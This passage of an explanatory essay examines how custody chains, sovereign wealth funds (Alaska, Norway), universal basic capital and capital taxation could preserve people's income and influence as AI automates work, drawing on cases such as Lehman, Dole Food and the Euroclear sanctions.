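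The clients eventually did much better than Madigan's report suggested. The dates come from *LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | Administrators offer clients a common procedure for returning assets |
| June 2013 | A settlement with Lehman's US broker takes effect and recovers over $9 billion for clients |
| September 2013 | These clients receive 100% of the value of their claims |
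| April 2014 | Ordinary creditors have received 100%, before interest |
| June 2015 | A final payment brings the clients in the US settlement to 110% |
| October 2025 | The administration ends |

Lehman's clients received over £23 billion in securities, investments and money. Those whose collateral Lehman had reused had given up their ownership rights, but they could still recover their claims in full because the company turned out to have more than it owed. If the company had been insolvent, they would have lost money.

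The trustee for Lehman's US broker moved more than 100,000 customer accounts to other firms within weeks, and their owners could use them again. But hedge funds and some other customers waited nearly five years to hear that they would get everything back, according to AsianInvestor's *Lehman crash leads to focus on hedge fund assets*. This is still good evidence for the system, because one of the largest bankruptcies in history did not wipe out clients' property. Such a long wait would be more serious for people who need their investments to pay for food.

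### Too many claims at Dole Food

Shareholders of the fruit company Dole Food could not establish how many shares they owned, even though nothing had failed at the company. On November 1, 2013, a buyout paid them $13.50 a share. Some sued, and the defendants agreed to pay another $2.74 a share plus interest to the outside shareholders covered by the settlement. Those shareholders had owned 36,793,758 shares, but the settlement's administrator received apparently valid claims for 49,164,415.

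This didn't mean that there were 12 million counterfeit shares. Laster found two main reasons why two people could honestly claim the same one.

Trades took three days to reach DTC's ledger, so it did not yet show the sales of about 32 million shares in the last three days before the buyout. If Ann sold 100 shares to Ben on October 31, the ledger still credited them to Ann's broker on November 1. Ann's broker and Ben could then both produce documents to support a claim.

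Other shares were on loan. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Suppose Carol owns 100 shares and her broker lends them to a short seller, who sells them to Dan. Dan now owns those shares, but Carol's account still shows 100. Her brokerage agreement may let the broker lend her shares without telling her. Short sellers had sold about 2.9 million Dole shares by the day before the buyout.

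An attempt to match the largest claims to DTC's ledger removed only 48,758 shares from the excess. The administrator then wrote to 127 of DTC's members to check their numbers, and only 18 answered. To find the true owners, the administrator would have needed records from over 800 banks and brokers, and perhaps from their clients too. Laster called the necessary audit "herculean". If everyone who claimed had received an equal amount per share, the true owners would have received only about $2.05 of each $2.74.

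Laster instead had the money sent to the registered holders, including Cede, which would pass it down the chain as it had the original $13.50. DTC charged $2,250 for this, while the claims process had already cost more than $180,000. Brokers then had to work out which of their customers to pay. If a broker made a mistake, the customer might never find out, and Laster left that risk with customers because they had chosen to hold shares through a broker.

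According to Laster, the same problem probably affects most such settlements. It was visible at Dole only because the excess was so large. Since 2024, US trades have settled in one day, down from three at the time of the Dole deal, which leaves fewer unfinished trades at any moment, but share lending continues. In normal times a saver whose shares are on loan notices nothing, since the broker makes up any dividend she misses, but problems arise when someone has to determine who owns which shares.

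### Sanctions at Euroclear

A solvent custodian with perfect records can still be unable to pay. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned transactions involving the reserves of Russia's central bank. Euroclear, a Brussels-based depository and one of the world's largest, held roughly €190 billion of these reserves, mostly in bonds. As the bonds matured, they turned into cash that Euroclear could not pay out.

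Private investors lost access to their securities less directly. A Russian who bought American shares typically held them through a Russian broker, which held them through Russia's National Settlement Depository, which had an account at Euroclear. In June 2022, the EU sanctioned the Russian depository. This froze everything in its Euroclear account, including the shares of people who were not under sanctions. Russia's finance minister later said that more than 3.5 million citizens had foreign assets frozen, worth about 1.5 trillion rubles in total. Investors could apply to the Belgian authorities for a release, but they had to show that they met the conditions, and they needed records and cooperation from several firms.

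These investors still own their securities. In the formula for human customers' share of output, sanctions leave the human-owned fraction of capital unchanged but cut the fraction of income that reaches its owners. Euroclear earns interest on the frozen cash and doesn't owe that interest to its Russian clients. Since 2024, the EU has taken most of the profit earned on the Russian central bank's cash and used it to help Ukraine. In 2025, Euroclear got permission to use about €3 billion of frozen cash to compensate Western clients whose money Russia had seized in response to the sanctions.

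In December 2025, the EU made its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets open-ended instead of renewing it every six months. EU leaders considered using the assets to back a loan to Ukraine, but decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion instead. The Russian central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court.

The EU froze property because of a war between states, which is a strong but unusual reason. The private investors' experience is still relevant to anyone who holds shares through a long chain of custodians, because a government could freeze their shares by acting against one firm in the chain, without accusing the investors of anything, finding them or knowing their names. In the pension takeovers in Argentina, Hungary and Poland, the governments at least had to offer savers something in exchange.

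### Holding shares directly

An American investor can ask a company to put her own name on its register. She then gets dividends and voting rights directly from the company, and a broker's bankruptcy doesn't affect her. Registration doesn't stop the company's managers from moving its assets elsewhere, as Jack Ma did with Alipay, or prevent a government freeze.

Direct ownership is also inconvenient. Someone who owned shares in 500 companies directly would have to deal with all of their registrars. Selling is usually slower, and it is harder to use the shares as security for a loan. Pooling avoids most of this work. If two customers of the same broker trade with each other, the broker can change two entries in its own records without involving the company or DTC. The Law Commission's *Intermediated Securities* (2021), a summary of its study, adds that savers can hold investments from many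 countries in one account. Pooling also lowers costs, which helps make index funds possible, so fewer people might own shares without it.

In Britain, investors can hold shares directly either on paper or through their own account in CREST, the central electronic system. Only a handful of firms offered individuals such accounts at the time of the study, and the cost had risen significantly in five years. Paper shares are also rare. The oil company Shell told the Digitisation Taskforce that only 0.7% of its shares were still on paper.

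The Law Commission preferred to improve the chain of intermediaries and considered giving investors an affordable way to hold shares directly. The government has instead decided that everyone should eventually use intermediaries. Digital registers will replace paper certificates before the end of 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Dematerialisation Market Action Taskforce* (2025, updated July 2026). Intermediaries must then make it easier for savers to use their rights before the remaining shareholders have to join the system. Linklaters' *Government progresses plans for share digitisation* lists tests for that step, including whether savers can exercise their rights effectively and get information promptly.

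*The Digitisation Taskforce Final Report*, by the individual shareholders' group ShareSoc, objects that the plan forces all investors to hold shares through financial institutions and will weaken shareholder activism. Small shareholders had told the taskforce that intermediaries gave them poor service, with delays, extra costs and obstacles to taking part in meetings. Some people may not respond when the time comes to move their shares. Computershare's *Digitisation Taskforce final report and government response* notes that the options could then include selling their shares or even forfeiture.

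### A saver with no wage

Suppose a broker fails when it should have 1,000,000 shares of a company for its customers but has only 950,000. The shares are worth $100 each, and the customers hold nothing else at the broker. Each customer gets 95% of what the broker owes them, and US insurance covers up to $500,000 of their remaining loss.

| Customer | Owed | Received from the pool | Insurance | Final loss |
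|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small saver | $100,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Comfortable family | $1 million | $950,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Rich investor | $20 million | $19 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Insurance limits apply to the missing part of an account, not the whole account, so they can protect a pension much larger than the limit. With a 5% shortfall, US insurance fully protects anyone with up to $10 million at the broker, and the British limit of £85,000 would protect someone with up to £1.7 million. Only a much larger shortfall, for example after a lender with control took half of the shares, would leave the comfortable family with a loss after insurance.

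Insurance works less well if a giant custodian fails. A 5% shortfall at a firm with $5 trillion of customers' securities would be $250 billion, while the US insurance fund holds only a few billion dollars. The industry would have to pay much more, or the government would have to step in.

Delay could be a bigger danger than loss for people who live on capital. Some of Lehman's clients couldn't use their accounts for five years. If the comfortable family spends $50,000 a year and is locked out for that long, it has to find $250,000 elsewhere. Without wages, it would have to borrow against an account whose contents nobody could confirm.

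Savers have little power over their custodians, but large investors in the same pool share their interest in preventing a shortfall. Customers bear any shortfall in proportion to their holdings, so a pension fund with a million shares loses the same percentage as a saver with ten, and the fund can afford lawyers and auditors. Small savers benefit from its vigilance, but they lose that benefit if large clients pay for separate accounts and leave the pool. Claims processes such as Dole's original one also favor large investors, who, as Laster observed, have systems for documenting what they own.

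A custodian also wants to keep its customers, but that protects people only while they bring in much of its business. If humans owned 2% of the wealth it looked after and AI-run companies owned the rest, it would risk little revenue by neglecting its human customers. Regulators could still punish it if the government cared about those customers. At Euroclear, governments made ownership records useless for the time being without changing them, which is close to the danger Kulveit warned of.

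Better technology could let savers check more for themselves. Laster suggests a distributed ledger, in which many computers keep identical copies of a complete record of who owns each share. AI could also do much of the audit that was too expensive at Dole. But it would need the brokers' records, and most of the firms that the administrator wrote to did not reply. A saver's AI adviser would therefore need a legal right to inspect the records of every firm in the chain between the saver and the company.

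People can also spread the risk. If the comfortable family splits its $1 million between two unrelated brokers and one fails, it still has half of its income while it waits. But both brokers would probably hold their American shares through DTC, so this does not help if the problem is at DTC.

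## Publicly owned capital in Alaska and Norway, and proposals to spread ownership

Better custody helps only people who own something, and the poorer half of American households own about 1% of the country's stock. A government can own capital on everyone's behalf, as Alaska and Norway have done for decades with oil money. Alaska pays each resident a yearly cash dividend, while Norway spends the income on public services.

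### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue into a Permanent Fund. Nobody can spend this principal without amending the state constitution, but the legislature can spend the income it earns. The state paid its first dividend, $1,000 a person, in 1982. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula that the state then used for over three decades:

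dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (net income of the last five years) ÷ number of eligible residents

For the 2016 dividend, the formula counted five years of the fund's income, about $13 billion. It set aside $1.36 billion of that, or a little over $2,100 per recipient. Because the formula used five years of income, one bad year in the markets could not wipe out the dividend.

Alaskans valued their dividends highly. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But oil prices later collapsed, leaving the state with a large deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each eligible resident received $1,022.

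State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment had let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so there was nothing for a governor to veto. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally forbids committing revenue to one purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The amendment exempted money going into the fund, but not the income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." According to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), the ruling also meant that the legislature's own cut in 2017 was constitutional.

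The formula is still in the statute, but lawmakers now choose the amount.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,100 | $1,022 |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | About $3,650 | $1,200 |

The formula's result for 2025 comes from Fortune (2025), and the payment from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The 2026 payment includes $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, reports that the $1,000 dividend of 2025 was the lowest ever after inflation. The 2022 dividend was $3,284, which also included energy relief, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Someone who has collected every dividend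 since 1982 has received about $55,000.

The money not paid out as dividends still benefits Alaskans by helping to fund the state government. Alaska has no income tax or sales tax, and the Juneau Independent reports that a yearly draw from the fund supplies more than 60% of the state's general-purpose budget. Paying the full formula dividend in 2026 would have cost about $1.5 billion more than the state paid. The governor's proposed budget, which included the full dividend, had a deficit of the same size, according to the Juneau Independent.

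Cutting the dividend instead of introducing a tax changes who benefits. The cut took about $2,450 from every recipient in 2026, while a 3% income tax would have taken $900 from someone earning $30,000 and $15,000 from someone earning $500,000. The cut was the worse option for the people whose spending depended most on the dividend.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts the government's income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Under a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The limit started at 4% of the fund's value and fell to 3% in 2017. A government can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. The actual return after inflation and costs averaged 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's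 *Key figures*. If the fund keeps earning 4.3% and parliament spends 3%, it will double in real terms in a little over 50 years without new oil money.

Norway's finance ministry sets the fund's investment strategy, and an arm of the central bank, Norges Bank Investment Management, buys the shares and votes them. The fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it can rarely decide a vote alone. In November 2025, it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but more than three quarters of the votes cast were in favor. Norwegians who disagree with how the fund votes can complain to a member of parliament, but they can't vote its shares themselves.

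Norwegians have no personal accounts in the fund and receive no dividend. Money from the fund goes into the national budget and pays for more than a fifth of spending, including schools, hospitals and pensions. Trammell and Ho therefore consider Norway's fund closer to universal basic services, in which the state provides necessities directly, than to Alaska's arrangement.

The table compares the two funds. Norway's total comes from NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Its dollar value uses the exchange rate implied by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Alaska's figures come from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

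| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Size of fund | $91.9 billion (June 2026) | 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.5 trillion (September 2026) |
| Fund per resident | About $124,000 | About $440,000 |
| Yearly draw per resident | About $5,400 | About $13,000 at 3% |
| Cash paid to each eligible person in 2026 | $1,200 | None |

Norway's arrangement protects people from sudden changes in the markets. The fund lost 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than a year's spending at 3%, but no family received a smaller check. The disadvantage is that parliament decides how the money is spent. Alaskans can spend their $1,200 however they like, whereas Norwegians influence what their $13,000 buys only by voting.

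Norway's guideline has less legal force than Alaska's statutory formula, yet Norwegian governments have mostly followed it for 25 years. One likely reason is that Norway also taxes wages and purchases heavily, so the fund never had to pay for most of the budget. Alaska had no such taxes, so when oil revenue dropped, the dividend had to compete with schools and police for money. A government that lost its revenue from taxing wages would be in a position more like Alaska's.

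### Five degrees of control

Trammell and Ho order proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives people over capital.

| Proposal | What people control |
|---|---|
| Charity from the rich | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same, plus some influence over how the state votes its shares |
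| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends and possibly votes |
| Universal basic capital with an off switch | The same, plus the power to stop particular machines |

They acknowledge that control has more than one dimension. A democratic state that owns 20% of a company and uses its votes aggressively may give citizens more influence than millions of people would have with a few shares each. The order also doesn't measure how reliably people get paid. In Alaska, the payment depends on a yearly budget vote, as a basic income would, even though the state owns the capital.

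Trammell and Ho draw on history to argue for giving people control. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed literate workers living close together in cities, where they could organize strikes. Workers replaced by robots would lose that leverage, but people who could switch off some of the machines would regain something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho include this idea to show how far control could go, but they call it potentially cartoonish and warn of immense risks if the switches could destroy critical infrastructure.

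Such a strike might not last long. If a tenth of all capital stopped working and the rest grew by 20% a year, the economy would return to its former size in about seven months, and the strikers would have given up the income from their own machines. The threat would be more serious if people controlled something that others could not quickly replace, such as power lines.

Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should hand out capital instead of cash that people could use to buy shares themselves. One reason is that people used to living on wages might save too little. Another is that widely held capital may protect everyone from a few very rich owners, as America's founders thought widespread gun ownership protected people's neighbors from an oppressive state. A public fund could also use its size to invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into, and could vote all its shares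 together. The usual argument for cash is that people generally know best what they need, and someone with a sick child may reasonably prefer medicine to voting shares.

### Stakes that nobody can sell

Growiec and colleagues say universal basic capital will keep reducing inequality only if people can neither transfer their stakes nor accumulate more of them.

Efforts to spread ownership can fail if people sell the capital they are given, as many did in Russia. In 1992, the Russian government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, exchangeable for shares in state companies. Inflation was extremely high and many families needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, though they got some of the most valuable companies through later deals with the government.

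A ban on sales prevents people from cashing in their stakes to pay for an operation or a house, even though a stake that pays $5,000 a year is worth $100,000 at an interest rate of 5%. It also prevents them from selling shares in a company whose conduct they dislike. If the state holds the stakes in a common pool and only passes on the income, universal basic capital differs little from a sovereign wealth fund. Alaska's dividend already works much like this, since residents can't sell their place in the program and lose it when they move away.

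Growiec and colleagues still see an advantage in stakes over a basic income. A stake grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a parliament has to keep raising a basic income, and the owners who pay for it would lobby for smaller increases. Alaska's experience suggests that this advantage holds only if lawmakers can't easily break the link between payments and capital. The state's formula tied the dividend to the fund's income, but lawmakers set the formula aside as soon as they needed the money. It is harder to take money from personal accounts without people noticing, though governments in Argentina, Hungary and Poland took over pension accounts.

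### What the current schemes would pay

The largest new scheme of this kind in the United States gives children investment accounts. Under a 2025 law, the government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028 whose family opens an account. The accounts, called Trump accounts, hold low-cost funds of mostly American shares. Families and others have been able to add up to $5,000 a year since July 2026, and the children generally can't withdraw anything before the year they turn 18. The computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan have pledged $250 to each of 25 million children born too early for the government's deposit.

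The next table assumes that the accounts earn 5% a year after inflation, and that the owner starts spending the returns at 18 but leaves the rest invested. It ignores taxes.

| Paid into the account | Value at 18 | Yearly income afterward |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at birth | $2,400 | $120 |
| $1,000 at birth and $5,000 every year | $143,000 | $7,150 |

An income of $120 a year would hardly make anyone a customer. If automation raised returns to 20%, the deposit alone would grow to about $26,600 and could pay $5,300 a year, which would help substantially if necessities did not become much more expensive. But at a 5% return, a child whose parents could afford to contribute the maximum would have about 60 times as much as a child with only the deposit. The accounts fail both parts of Growiec and colleagues' condition, since families can add to them and the children can eventually sell everything.

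The deposits for all four years of births also total only around $14 billion, or about 0.03% of the value of the stock that American households own.

AI companies have suggested larger schemes. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a national public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI did not say how much money companies and the government would put in. In the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed that every year large companies give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to all adults. Altman estimated that within a decade each adult could receive about $13,500 a year.

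People could sell the shares they received under Altman's plan, but they would get new ones the next year, so one bad decision would not ruin them for life. Altman also wanted courts to refuse to enforce any contract in which people sold or borrowed against their future payments. People could therefore spend what they had received without losing later payments, a protection missing from Russia's program, which gave each person a single voucher.

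Stakes in AI companies alone would pay each person very little at today's prices. At its offering price, Anthropic's outstanding stock was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $3,200 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the public owned the whole company and drew 5% of its value a year, each person would get $160 a year, or $16 if the public owned only 10% of the company.

Replacing wages would take far more capital. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, giving every American $30,000 a year would require about $204 trillion, more than the total wealth of American households. At a 20% payout, it would require $51 trillion, slightly less than the value of the stocks those households own. Public ownership could therefore support people at a decent level if automation made capital much more productive, but only if the public owned a large part of it.

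Korinek and Lockwood treat public funds and universal basic capital as preparation for an AI economy. They also favor windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. These measures work as insurance, like the AI stocks in Andrew Chen's model. A government that waits to buy shares until AI has become extremely profitable will pay more for them, but one that buys early risks a fall in their value. If it borrows $1,000 per person to buy AI stocks and they lose half their value, taxpayers owe $500 per person more than the stocks are worth.

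### Taxing capital that can leave

A government that owns too little capital can tax other people's, but their capital may move abroad. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. With a return of r a year, and if all returns are reinvested and nothing wears out, after t years

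capital in the low-tax country ÷ capital in the high-tax country = 2 × (1 + r)^t − 1

| Yearly return | Ratio after one year | Time until the ratio reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | About 8 years |
| 20% | 1.4 | About 2 years |
| 100% | 3 | About 7 months |

This shift can happen without any factory moving. At a 5% return, a government has most of a decade to notice the problem and negotiate with its neighbor, but at 100% it loses half of its relative position before the next budget. The shift is even faster when machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, as AI chips do, because owners can replace them somewhere else.

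Full automation would also let capital move to more places. Factories today need workers, and skilled workers are scarce, but a robot factory could operate in an empty desert, at sea or in space. Tax havens now have small economies because they have few people, so large countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. In 2010, for example, the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers. The law helped end Swiss banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous.

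Some proposals try to collect money from capital before it can leave the country, or regardless of where it is. Growiec and colleagues mention a plan to make companies contribute to a public fund according to their sales in the country, so that moving a factory abroad would not reduce their contribution. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". This plan works only if the main countries agree on the cap.

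Shares solve part of the problem because an owner is entitled to dividends wherever the company operates. Norway could not tax a data center in Texas, but its fund receives part of the profit. Norway still depends on American law and on the custodians that hold its shares. The fund generally can't invest in private companies, so it has to wait for companies such as OpenAI to list.

Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances especially heavily and using some of the money to top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. They expect this tax to reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. Around half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it would do little to change how much they save. They also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations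 must. With a 10% minimum, someone with $1 billion would have to spend $100 million a year. The rule would make rich owners spend more, but it would not give anyone else a say in what they bought.

### Whether democracy outlasts labor's value

All these policies need a government that answers to its citizens. Trammell and Patel think that democracy can survive after labor loses most of its value, and that redistribution should then become easier. The state would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep large fortunes, and voters generally consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

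Trammell and Patel's argument about power is more speculative. They answer the worry that people will lose the vote once nobody needs their work by arguing that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI may let many people do great damage, for instance by engineering a virus, and a society could deliberately spread enough of this "real power" for everyone to have a say. They compare this to people having to start going to the gym once physical work no longer kept them fit.

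The commenter writing as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing. Biological weapons kill people, so they would be little threat to a state that ran mostly on machines. If they did give people leverage, the state would have reason to treat a large free population as a danger and reduce it. The commenter adds that human control of the state doesn't rest only on the economy. Human officials make the state's decisions, human soldiers and police enforce them, and citizens can revolt. AI could weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaced workers.

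The commenter is right about biological weapons, and an off switch would fit Trammell and Patel's argument better because it threatens machines instead of people. But a government would have the same reason to remove the switches as to disarm the population. Removing them would be much harder if the government's own officials and soldiers were still human, or if AI systems refused to help.

Oil states offer some evidence on whether governments stay democratic when they don't depend on taxing their people's work. Many of them are autocracies, and political scientists have long argued that oil income helps rulers ignore their citizens. Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries, but it had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969. Alaska's politicians still negotiate the dividend every year, and voters can remove them. In 2026, the state house wanted a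 $1,500 payment and the senate $1,000, before negotiators settled on $1,200. Alaska, too, had working elections before the oil money arrived, and both governments still rely on human workers, police and officials, so neither case can show whether elections would constrain a government that didn't.
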